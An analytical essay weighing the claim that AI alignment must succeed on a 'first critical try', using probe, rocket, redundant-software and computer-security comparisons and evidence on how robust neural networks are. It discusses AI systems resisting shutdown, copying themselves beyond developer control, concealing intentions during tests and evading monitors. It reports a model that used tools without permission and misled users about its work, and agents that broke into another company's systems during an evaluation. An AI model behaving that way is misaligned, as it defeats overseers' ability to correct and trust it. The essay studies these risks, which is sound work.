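Rocket engineers can often fly, see what failed and fly again. The makers of a space probe get one flight. They can still send the probe new software, but only if its antenna and receiver work, and only if the code that installs updates works too. If the fault is in one of those parts, they can do nothing about it. In his 2017 talk, Soares gave this as a reason to expect alignment to be difficult:

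1. Engineers can repair a launched probe only through the probe's own receiver and update code.
2. So they can't repair a fault in those parts, which have to work from the start.
3. People can correct an AI smarter than themselves only if the parts of it that permit correction work.
4. So those parts have to work the first time anyone deploys such an AI.

A probe can have many bugs as long as its makers can still communicate with it, so the whole system doesn't have to be perfect.

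An off switch is one of the parts that permit correction, and Soares described a failed attempt to design one. He wanted to combine two objectives, one for normal work and one for shutting down, under three conditions: an operator can switch between them, the system has no incentive to influence the choice, and it does have an incentive to keep the switch working. One idea was to give the system the same expected score whether or not anyone presses the button. The system then has no reason to interfere with the button, but this is mathematically the same as treating a press as impossible, so the system would approve an update that deleted the button as useless code. In 2017 Soares knew of no design that met all three conditions.

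Step 3 is false for an ordinary chatbot. Its developers can correct it without its cooperation by stopping the program on their own servers, loading an earlier copy of the weights or training it further. The comparison starts to hold for an AI that can copy itself to computers its developers don't control, or convince them that nothing needs correcting.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in 2025, in *A Cursed Problem*, the tenth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the summary in Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the chapter compares alignment with space probes, whose defects often appear only after launch; with nuclear reactors, where a reaction can outrun the people trying to stop it; and with computer security. The central difficulty, on their account, is the gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill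 everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it could do both and so must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it.

The "first critical try" is the first occasion on which nobody could undo a failure of alignment. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) began by asking what the phrase means and whether the claim behind it is true. The phrase tends to merge the claims that failure is irreversible, that tests can't reproduce the real conditions, and that there is no time to try again.

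The loss of the Mars Polar Lander couldn't be undone, although a test on Earth could have revealed the fault. The lander, which Adler mentions in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disappeared in December 1999. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory concluded that sensors in the legs had probably registered a false touchdown as the legs unfolded, so the software cut the engines about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs could produce false signals, but a ground test missed them because the sensors were wired wrongly. The team corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the test. NASA had time for another attempt, and landed a similar craft, Phoenix, in 2008.

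### Can people undo a failure?

Unlike probe engineers, AI developers can restore a saved copy of the old model if a new one misbehaves. They can also try a risky training method on a small model before using it on a large one. Restoring the old model doesn't undo damage the new one has done, and some of it, such as a deleted file or a leaked secret, may be permanent, but most such losses are survivable.

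Adler's example of an irreversible failure is a misaligned superintelligence that spreads across the internet like a virus. Reloading last month's weights in the laboratory would not remove the copies outside. He reports that Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who is sceptical of catastrophic AI risk, also expects an AI to escape like this at some point and do significant damage. Lee doubts that the damage could include human extinction. Whether an escape is irreversible therefore depends on what the system can do once it is out, and a weak system might cause costly damage that people could still repair.

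Adler also considers whether people could avoid the problem by detecting a failure early and switching the system off before it can escape. He replies that the detection scheme would then have to work on the first try that matters. He admits he is torn, because it seems that some scheme like this should add safety. It surely adds some, since people can test an alarm against many weaker systems and install a second alarm in case the first one fails. But they can't test it against a system clever enough to fool it without taking the risk they wanted to avoid.

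### Can a test reproduce the real conditions?

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the testing problem with a co-worker called Bob, in a passage from the book's online supplement that a reader quoted under Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. In their example, you are considering making Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town to see if he abuses his power. He behaves well, but the townspeople were watching and could have beaten him up and denied him the job, and he never had the option of ordering the army to intimidate parliament. You therefore learn little from the trial about what he would do once nobody could stop him.

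Researchers could try to fool an AI into believing that it has real power. According to the supplement, they would need a theory of the AI's thinking to know whether the deception had worked, and another of how that thinking changes as the AI becomes more capable. Neither theory would have been tested in the conditions that matter.

A new environment doesn't always make a difference. One commenter pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Bob's promotion is more worrying because it changes what he can gain by behaving badly, so his behavior beforehand may not predict his behavior afterward. Soares's stress argument similarly depended on a system that could gain by deceiving its operators. But the promotion matters only if Bob has bad motives, and the example doesn't show how often training produces them.

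Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on alignment at OpenAI, expects many Bobs, each somewhat more capable than the last, rather than a single promotion. They would begin as interns and later manage teams, and one might be the real mayor of a town before any of them governed a country. For a disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak thinks is very unlikely. He expects accidents that grow in size and that people can learn from.

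The first reply to Barak's post was that even with gradual progress, people must still move from systems whose failures they can learn from to systems whose failures would kill them. Barak and his critics are partly addressing different points. If capabilities grow smoothly, the last system that people can safely test will closely resemble the first one that they can't, so a method that works on one is more likely to work on the other, but people still have to take that last step. Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between the two kinds of system. Some of their argument holds without a clean break, since a small increase in ability could still turn a hopeless rebellion by an AI into a promising one.

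A misaligned AI that expected its developers to replace it with a model that had other aims would have a reason to act at once, even if its chances were poor, and its failed attempt would warn everyone. If it expected later models to share its aims, it could wait for them. Barak doubts that a model would care only about taking over, identify with its successors and lie low on their behalf. A commenter asked him to suppose that models did cooperate in this way, and that all those above some level of ability could hide reliably. Researchers could then catch and study only models below that level, but their methods would have to work on systems far above it. Experiments on existing models could already provide evidence about whether models have this loyalty to their successors.

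Another commenter offered a reason to expect trouble as systems grow. A model trained against an imperfect score often looks good at first, then gets worse in ways the score misses as training continues. Barak accepted that larger scale can bring new problems, but he expects people to see them develop. He objected to the book's fictional AI, Sable, turning dangerous during one short run on 200,000 chips, which he considered a small addition to its earlier training. His objection weakens that story more than it weakens the general worry about scale.

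### Is there time for more tries?

Some critics say that "first try" is a misnomer. If it means the first system that could disempower humanity, people will have aligned, or failed to align, a long series of weaker systems by then, so "last try" would be a better name. This is fair, but the name settles little. People could have only one attempt at that system and still benefit from the earlier practice, just as an athlete with only one Olympic final benefits from years of training.

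The number of earlier tries matters less if they come too fast to learn from. Barak raised this problem in an earlier essay, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years for the rate of deaths per kilometre travelled to fall roughly a hundredfold. He thought AI might go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships within a decade. Aviation also had a simple measure of success, whether a plane landed safely, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. Barak thinks there will be many tries but a shortage of time, and he seems right about both.

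Repeated tries help only if developers learn the right lessons from them. Several people replied to Barak that AI systems already fail visibly, and that companies patch each failure without fixing its cause. One wanted models to get close to zero failures on present safety tests before anyone built more capable ones. Another warned against aiming for zero, because researchers with that target would take any fall in the failure rate as progress. Barak allowed that people might explain the failures away. In that case, he wrote, humanity would have had many shots and missed them all, rather than missing its only one. This is a serious concession, because it places the danger in how people work on the problem, which they can change, rather than in the nature of the problem.

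### What it costs to succeed first time

In April 2023, SpaceX launched Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, and it blew up before reaching orbit. Yudkowsky commented on Twitter that aligning a powerful AI was like the challenge Elon Musk would have faced if Starship had needed to land safely on its first flight. Many people, including the investor Paul Graham, replied that it hadn't needed to. The rocket carried nobody, and losing it was cheaper than spending years making sure it would work. A sympathetic writer explained that Yudkowsky meant that if Musk *had* needed to succeed the first time, he couldn't have done it, because humans can't do that sort of thing.

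The explosion is poor evidence for this claim, because a company that accepts a risk of failure shows little about what it could do if it didn't. One commenter asked a better question, which was how much more a first-time success would have cost. Suppose that launching a powerful AI without a takeover is exactly as hard as flying such a rocket correctly on its first flight. Adding 10% to the cost would be a real but manageable burden. Doubling it would be a problem, though nowhere near doom. If the cost rises tenfold, somebody has to solve a hard political problem, because competitors who skip the extra work will get there first. The commenter concluded from SpaceX's failure only that never failing would have cost at least 1%, or maybe 10%, more.

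An opponent answered that reliability gets expensive much faster than that, and that even good engineers almost never get a new and complicated design right without feedback. The first commenter agreed that engineers need feedback but said the opponent had confused having no chance to experiment with having no chance to retry after a failure. A trapeze artist who performs without a net can't try again after a fall, but she has practised over a net. Similarly, Apollo 10 took a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface and came back, and Apollo 11 then landed at the first attempt.

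This commenter thinks Yudkowsky's argument really rests on a large difference in cost. If succeeding the first time adds 10% to the cost of a rocket, Yudkowsky must think it adds something like 1,000% to the cost of AI, because people learn so much less about alignment from safe experiments. I have found no better statement of what the Starship comparison depends on. The commenter thought such a large difference was conceivable but would bet against it.

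If the premise is true, the case for pessimism depends on how little people can learn from safe tests, which brings the dispute back to Bob.

Although SpaceX was prepared to lose the rocket, it misjudged how the launch would affect its neighbours. At lift-off, the engines broke up much of the launch pad and threw debris and dust further than the company had predicted, some of it into inhabited areas. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded Starship while it investigated.

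### Three programs and a vote

Soares gave an example of the extra care that goes into probes. NASA, he said, sometimes has three independent teams write the same software from the same specification. The spacecraft runs all three programs and goes with the majority, on the theory that they are unlikely to share a bug. The potential gain is large. If each program fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, then at least two of the three fail together with probability

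3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* = 0.001

or about three times in a million. Two programs that share a bug can outvote the correct one, however, so everything depends on the independence.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested that assumption three decades earlier, with partial funding from NASA. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To be accepted, each had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared their answers with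 those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) uses the individual failure rates to put the expected number of shared failures at 127 if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with great confidence.

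Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is fine in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson had studied one small problem, and they claimed only that voting may give less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

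AI now makes it easy to repeat the experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to a range of AI coding agents and admitted 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. If failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once.

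These results strengthen Soares's case for caution, although they weaken the example he uses to make it. They also matter for proposals to have AI models monitor other AI models, such as Kraus's suggestion that cheap, fast models could review a powerful system's messages for signs of malice. Monitors trained on similar data may overlook the same things. Adding monitors would probably still help, but developers should measure how often they fail together before multiplying their error rates to estimate the chance that all of them fail.

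### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for how it reported its work to users. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without permission, and it was more prone to mislead users about what it had and hadn't done.

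Much of this fits Barak's picture. The misbehaviour was partial and visible, tests caught it before the public had the model, and OpenAI could decline to release the model. Origo adds that the company may train the underlying model further, an option nobody had with the Mars Polar Lander. Outsiders were also reacting to AI failures. In the same week, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Kraus reads the book as assuming that society will sleepwalk into superintelligence, and the investigation counts a little against that assumption.

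Progress in alignment, however, didn't carry over reliably even between neighbouring versions. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within more safety limits overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but some measures got worse again with the next model, GPT-6.1. Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

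The faults in GPT-6.1 also resemble faults in a probe's receiver more than ordinary bugs, because they interfere with people's ability to correct the system. People correct an AI partly by using its reports about its work, and they rely on it to stay within the limits they set. OpenAI noticed the misleading reports because its testers could find out what the model had done. A more capable model that misled them more skilfully could score better on the same tests.

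## The security comparison: what a security mindset is

Soares's third comparison is with computer security, where software has to survive an intelligent search for its flaws. Yudkowsky makes much the same comparison with the phrase "security mindset", which he took from the security expert Bruce Schneier. People in the AI dispute use the phrase to mean a habit of looking for ways a system could fail, a forecast that alignment will be hard in the way security is, or a standard that a safe system has to meet. Pope's objections are strong against the forecast but barely apply to the habit.

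### Schneier's ants

Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained no ants, only a card for the address the company should post them to. The friend was surprised that ants could come in the mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. He had a similar thought about SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership: he could paint his own on somebody else's valuables and then call the police.

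Schneier writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while people with a security mindset think about how to make them fail. He doesn't restrict this to computers and makes no claim about how hard any particular problem is.

Several of his readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader made a better distinction. Engineers mostly ask about failures nobody causes on purpose, such as a flood softening the soil under a building or lightning striking a power line, while security professionals ask what happens when somebody clever tries to make the system fail. The reader added that floods and lightning are often much more likely than sabotage, so in practice it can be wiser to listen to the engineer.

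### The password file

Yudkowsky thinks imagining attacks is the easier half of the mindset. In November 2017 he wrote two dialogues about the harder half, beginning with MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. In it Coral, a computer security professional, tells Amber, a philanthropist, that many programmers can imagine an attack and block it, which she calls "ordinary paranoia", but that fewer defend against mistakes in their own assumptions. Her main example is a computer that has to check its users' passwords.

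Suppose a computer keeps a file of names and passwords. An attacker who reads the file can log in as anybody, so a programmer with ordinary paranoia hides it in a protected part of the disk. The users are then safe only if no attacker can read that part, and the code that protects it may have bugs.

Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and the attacker can look for it. Amber answers that the attacker now has to steal two things instead of one. Coral asks why she doesn't encrypt the key as well, and hide seven keys in seven places. Amber can tell that this is silly but can't say why.

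Coral's explanation is that an attacker's chances of finding each key are not independent. If they were, and each was one in ten, seven keys would cut the risk to 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. But someone who has already read two hidden files has probably found a way to read the whole disk, including the other five keys. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw like that, the risk is at least 5% however many keys Amber hides. Shared faults likewise invalidated the calculation for majority voting in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Each new hiding place also needs new code, which may contain a bug that exposes the disk.

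Coral would rather store a hash of each password than the password itself. A hash is the output of a function *h* that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to run backwards. When a user chooses the password *p*, the computer saves *h*(*p*) and discards *p*. When somebody later types *q*, the computer lets them in if *h*(*q*) equals *h*(*p*). An attacker who steals the file has *h*(*p*), but typing that in won't work, because the computer will hash it again and get something else. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk.

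Hashing still assumes that nobody can run *h* backwards. But the designer has replaced a doubtful assumption with a much better one, because cryptographers test hash functions in public and probably nobody has tested Amber's hiding places. Weak passwords are still a problem, because a thief can hash the word "password" and look for a match. Coral adds a salt, a random string for each user that the computer mixes in before hashing, so that the thief has to repeat the guesswork for every user. She also keeps the file hard to read in case the hash fails. She accepts extra layers as long as one of them is strong enough to protect the passwords by itself.

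Coral's second illustration comes from *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Companies that didn't want replies to their emails used a return address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Somebody registered it and began receiving the companies' undeliverable messages, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever employee could have prevented this by working out what might arrive there, but refusing to use an address the company didn't control would have worked just as well and required less cleverness.

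In an AI example from the same dialogue, Yudkowsky recalls suggesting that people measure how fast an AI system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. The person he was talking to thought such rapid progress unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the system should stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, so that nobody has to guess. For the same reason, he wants operators to approve each new ability before the system uses it, rather than rely on someone pressing a stop button in time.

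This is good advice even if AI resembles secure software in no other way. Half of it is easy to follow with neural networks, because ordinary code outside the network can pause a training run. The other half is harder because nobody can get a list of a network's abilities by reading its weights, so developers can't simply switch on the ones they have approved.

A commenter found a problem with another of Coral's examples. She mocks websites that require capitals and punctuation, because they reject a phrase of four random words but accept "rA1nbow!". She says they should instead measure a password's entropy, or how unpredictable it is. The commenter pointed out that unpredictability depends on how the user chose the password, which the website can't see. A program that picks at random from all strings of 6 to 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ options, but it could still pick "aaaaaaaaaa".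 Software can estimate a password's strength, but Coral's deeper solution also relied on an assumption that needed checking, namely that a website can measure entropy from the password alone.

### A search for loopholes

Amber wonders why security should be harder than preventing crashes, since programmers want to avoid both. Coral answers with some numbers. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input is one of these with probability

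10¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰

so at a billion inputs a second the first failure would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds. The universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. An attacker who understands the code, however, may be able to work out one of the bad inputs and type it in.

Amber concludes that the difficulty lies in facing a clever opponent. Coral says she is almost right, but that the difficulty comes from something *selecting* for the rare inputs, whether or not it is a person with bad intentions.

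Soares made the same point in 2017. A program may have a dozen flaws that are harmless in normal use but harmful when an attacker finds and combines them. He thought AI would face a similar problem, because an AI that searches a huge range of options for the best score will often find it in an extreme situation its designers never pictured. He added that he was not warning about hostile AI. He said alignment research is "all about finding ways to prevent adversarial behavior" before it arises, and that trying to outsmart an arbitrarily intelligent adversary is "a losing game".

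### What Pope's objections touch

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope treats the security mindset as a way to predict what will go wrong, and his main objections apply to that use of it. If neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a cryptosystem, and if no enemy adapts to each new training method, then a security expert's sense of what usually goes wrong may be a poor guide to alignment.

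A commenter in a later discussion replied that Pope had misunderstood the phrase. Schneier introduced it with an example about ants, whereas Pope seemed to have in mind something closer to good programming practice. On this view, people can still ask how a chatbot might fail, even though prompting one is unlike writing a software library. Users have often got chatbots to answer questions that their developers meant them to refuse.

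The commenter was right about Schneier but a little unfair to Pope, because Yudkowsky does make forecasts. In his second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Mr Topaz runs a company that plans to send drones around poor countries to buy and sell goods, and he intends to think about security once he has a prototype. Coral puts the odds against his building a secure system at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. Coral then suggests that the same difficulty may arise wherever a complex system has to withstand "strong external or internal optimization pressures", and Yudkowsky plainly has AI in mind. Pope can fairly ask for evidence that alignment belongs in this group, which a story about drones doesn't provide.

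Pope's objections, including his example of the swapped layers, don't undermine the habit of looking for failure. A researcher with a security mindset would have suspected that the swap might break the network, run the test and found that it mostly didn't. Looking for failure produces a list of possible problems, and testing shows which are real.

That also means that a long list of possible failures doesn't show how likely disaster is. Another commenter complained that security experts have a bad incentive, because people remember when an expert dismisses a danger that turns out to be real but soon forget a false alarm. An expert who wants a good reputation will therefore list everything that could go wrong. The habit is still useful for finding flaws, but the incentive is a good reason not to judge the chance of disaster by the length of the list.

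Soares's standard, that a system must survive a search for loopholes, is harder to judge. Pope accepts that it applies once a company releases a model, because some users will hunt for prompts that make it misbehave. He denies that it applies to training, where he sees no adversary. But Soares meant a search by the AI itself, which doesn't require an adversary. Whether training contains or produces such a search depends on how networks learn, so a definition of "security mindset" can't settle it.

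Pope also objects more generally that most fields aren't like computer security and that most people find the security mindset counterintuitive. If it were useful in many other fields, he argues, far more people would have practice with it. Schneier's readers would dispute the premise, since they thought engineers, police officers and accountants all look for failure as part of their jobs. Few people outside security need to defend against an intelligent search, so we can't infer much about alignment from how rare the skill is until we know whether alignment involves such a search.

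### Is the mindset a rare gift?

Coral calls the security mindset a "distinct cognitive talent" that even a genius may lack. She thinks Mr Topaz can't make up for lacking it by hiring an adviser, because he would reject any advice that was expensive to follow. Her evidence is mostly the state of the internet, which she thinks would be far safer if the talent were common.

A commenter who had worked at a fraud-prevention consultancy gave another explanation for the state of the internet. Large companies lose money to fraud every year, but the losses are a tiny fraction of their costs, so they buy moderate protection and decline the elaborate kind that security experts recommend. If that is right, weak security often reflects what companies are willing to pay for rather than a shortage of talent. Coral herself agrees that it makes sense to fix bugs as they appear when a product can't destroy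 anything important.

There is also little evidence that people either have the security mindset or don't. Schneier only speculated about how much of it is innate, and he was writing about a University of Washington course that tried to teach it. One student in the course noticed that a car dealership had handed over her car when she gave only her last name. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogues had taken a security class where the exam scores clustered around one peak, whereas an all-or-nothing talent might have produced two. Another commenter described a medical equipment company that put one of its own developers in charge of security and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real experts. A defender of Yudkowsky conceded that Yudkowsky had given little evidence that the mindset is often untrainable, and said that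 he had wanted to draw attention to the idea rather than prove it.

The commenter who attacked the entropy example also said that PayPal's founders had no idea at the start that they would have to deal with fraud, yet the company succeeded largely because it learned to fight it. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, likewise credits PayPal's early battle against fraud with security innovations that are still in use. This is a counterexample to Coral's claim that nobody can add security afterwards. It doesn't show that people without the talent can learn it, because PayPal's co-founder Max Levchin may have had it all along. PayPal also survived the losses it learned from, so the example is encouraging about alignment only to the extent that early failures of AI are survivable too.

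The same critic disputed Coral's claim that a secure operating system needs every exposed part, and everything those parts touch, to be robust. The operating system Qubes runs programs in separate compartments, so a break-in to one needn't spread to the others. Roughly speaking, only the software that separates the compartments has to be perfect. Others replied that Qubes can't protect data inside a compartment that an attacker has entered, and that it works because security experts led the project and put security ahead of speed and convenience from the start. The critic accepted the second point. Qubes is still a useful warning to pessimists, because a problem that looks hopeless when every part must be perfect may become manageable once someone divides it differently.

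None of this would remove the concern about alignment, because people can argue for it from facts about training, whether or not programmers have a security mindset. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, since good scores are a way to get influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such a system.

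### *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*

In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), Ben Pace built on Christiano's argument in a reply to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Shah had said that people build useful things by understanding the parts and combining them deliberately, so a better understanding of AI makes it more likely that AI systems will do what people want. Pace replied that understanding can make a system more useful without making it more secure. A small mistake in building a bridge leaves a weak bridge, but a small mistake in building a powerful AI may leave something like a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them and waits for a chance to collapse.

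Pace compares developers to prison staff who put inmates to work in offices. If the guards begin to watch office block 17, the inmates will do better work there and dig their tunnel under block 18. Similarly, a tool that reveals some of an AI's reasoning may only move the harmful reasoning to where the tool can't detect it. Shah, summarising the post for his newsletter, added that using such a tool during training would select for models whose bad reasoning it misses. But the prison example assumes that the inmates already want to escape, so it shows why partial monitoring may fail against a hostile AI, not how likely training is to produce one.

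Shah replied that developers "can just not build powerful adversarial optimizers". He would rather make AI systems that try to do what people want, and if that proves impossible, limit their power or not build them. He would try to secure a hostile and more powerful AI only as a last resort. He also listed ways the problem might never arise: very capable systems may have no explicit goals, people's abilities may grow alongside those of AI, or each generation of aligned systems may help align the next. All this assumed gradual progress, and he said he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump.

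Shah still saw a need for some security-like thinking. If developers rely on a detector to catch hostile systems before they become powerful, one missed case could create an adversary, so the detector must be extremely reliable. That is hard to achieve, but developers would not also need to defend against an enemy that adapts, because nothing clever is working against the detector at that stage.

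A commenter under Pace's post answered that MIRI, like Shah, wants to avoid creating hostile AI, and quoted Soares's remarks about preventing hostile behaviour. Yudkowsky had also written that security against a superintelligence is unobtainable, so the first line of defence must be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, with a concrete bunker at most a precaution in case that fails. Shah agreed that everyone shared this aim, and explained that he had been responding to Pace's argument, not MIRI's. In his own essay, Pope also urges researchers to look for methods that don't create hostile intelligences, and notes that Yudkowsky wants this too but thinks it is much harder.

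The remaining disagreement is about how much to take for granted. Yudkowsky proposes asking whether an AI would do harm if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would, he counts that as a bug, even if the AI is too weak to do harm today. Shah doesn't expect future systems to pursue extreme outcomes. He thinks they will probably be uncertain about their goals and pick up human caution, and he hopes that smaller failures will reveal the dangers nobody foresaw.

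Shah agreed that a design that passed the test would be better, other things being equal. But he expected it to take far more time and effort, and he said that whether people can spare them is an empirical question. Yudkowsky's own character Coral makes this objection harder to answer when she tells Amber that any fast way of building something carefully can be turned into an even faster way of building it carelessly. A developer who insists on the safer design would therefore need a large lead over its rivals, or some way to persuade them to wait.

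## What neural networks tolerate that rockets and cryptosystems do not

Pope distrusts the engineering comparisons because neural networks tolerate changes that would wreck a rocket or a cryptosystem. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* gives five examples. People can usually swap a network's layers, add and subtract its skills, join parts of separately trained networks, make networks bigger, or change training settings and still get a working network. Experiments support all five to some degree, with exceptions. Drawing a conclusion about alignment from any of them requires further argument.

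### Swapping layers

Nearby layers of a language model can usually be swapped without much harm. By contrast, Pope writes that swapping a computer's hard drive for its processor would cause "instant failure at best", and a rocket with a fuel tank in place of a fin would also fail. The order of cryptographic steps matters too, since adding the salt after hashing a password makes the salt nearly useless.

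This works because of how the layers connect. A layer doesn't replace the numbers it receives. It calculates a correction and adds it to them, so the numbers for each token form a running sum that passes up through the network. If *x* is the sum so far and one layer calculates the correction *f*(*x*), the next layer receives *x* + *f*(*x*). Suppose that next layer calculates a correction *g*. In the normal order, the two layers together produce

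*x* + *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x* + *f*(*x*))

and after a swap they produce

*x* + *g*(*x*) + *f*(*x* + *g*(*x*))

If both corrections are small compared with *x*, adding one of them to *x* hardly affects the other, and both lines roughly equal *x* + *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*). Without a running sum, the two orders would give *g*(*f*(*x*)) and *f*(*g*(*x*)), which needn't resemble each other.

Work on image networks supports this explanation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts that image networks with a running sum still worked after layers were deleted, while those without one did not. Deleting layers from a language model in the same way did almost no damage, except at the first layer.

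Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, then ran the altered models on a million tokens of text. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy with no retraining, though interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. Swaps did less harm than deletions, which fits the explanation, because both layers' corrections still reach the sum after a swap.

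*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) tested the 32-layer version of Llama 2 with its middle layers run backwards, in random order, or side by side with their results averaged. The model's scores declined gradually as more layers were rearranged. The researchers compared the layers to painters on an assembly line, each adding a few strokes to the same canvas. The middle layers don't all do the same job, though. When the researchers replaced them with copies of the central one, the model's scores soon fell to the level of guessing. Reordering hurt mathematics most. Given a word problem about buying clothes, the side-by-side version set up the right sums but calculated that three pairs of shorts at $16.50 each cost $50.50 instead of $49.50.

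Work from 2026 shows more precisely where this tolerance ends. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that running layers 18 to 22 of the model Qwen3-8B twice raises its accuracy on a set of exam questions, again without retraining. But accuracy collapses when the repeated or skipped stretch includes layers from both before and after layer 6. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports that the model LLaDA, with eight layers skipped, kept 94% of its score on school maths problems when no skipped layers were next to each other, and 40% when they were allowed to be. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) finds that looped models, a group of newer designs that run the same layers several times, tolerate swaps less well.

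So Pope's first observation holds for the middle of most networks, and rockets and cryptosystems have nothing comparable. It doesn't hold for every part of a network or every design.

### Adding and subtracting skills

Adding or removing pieces at random will eventually get a cryptosystem hacked and a rocket blown up, as Pope puts it. With neural networks, developers can do something similar using plain arithmetic. They fine-tune a model on a task and subtract the old weights from the new ones:

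τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

Here θ stands for the full list of weights, and τ, the task vector, is the list of changes that fine-tuning made. To combine two tasks A and B, they add both sets of changes to the original model:

θ(new) = θ(original) + λ(τ(A) + τ(B))

where λ is a multiplier that they choose by testing a few values.

A very small network might have only three weights, 2.0, 5.0 and 1.0. Fine-tuning it to recognise traffic signs gives 2.4, 5.0 and 0.9, so the first task vector is (0.4, 0, −0.1). Fine-tuning the original to classify satellite photographs gives 2.0, 4.7 and 1.1, so the second is (0, −0.3, 0.1). With λ = 1, adding both vectors to the original weights gives 2.4, 4.7 and 1.0. The combined network keeps the largest change from each task, because the two tasks mostly altered different weights. Their changes to the third weight were opposite and cancelled out.

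*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) did this with eight image tasks, including recognizing traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs. Models that combined two tasks kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialist models, and the best model that combined all eight kept 91.2%. The task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, which is the large-scale version of altering different weights. The exceptions were related tasks, such as two that involve reading digits.

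Subtracting a task vector also works. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic passages in its output from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, the share fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well. Of the experiments behind Pope's list, this one is the closest to alignment because it changed how a model behaves rather than what it can do.

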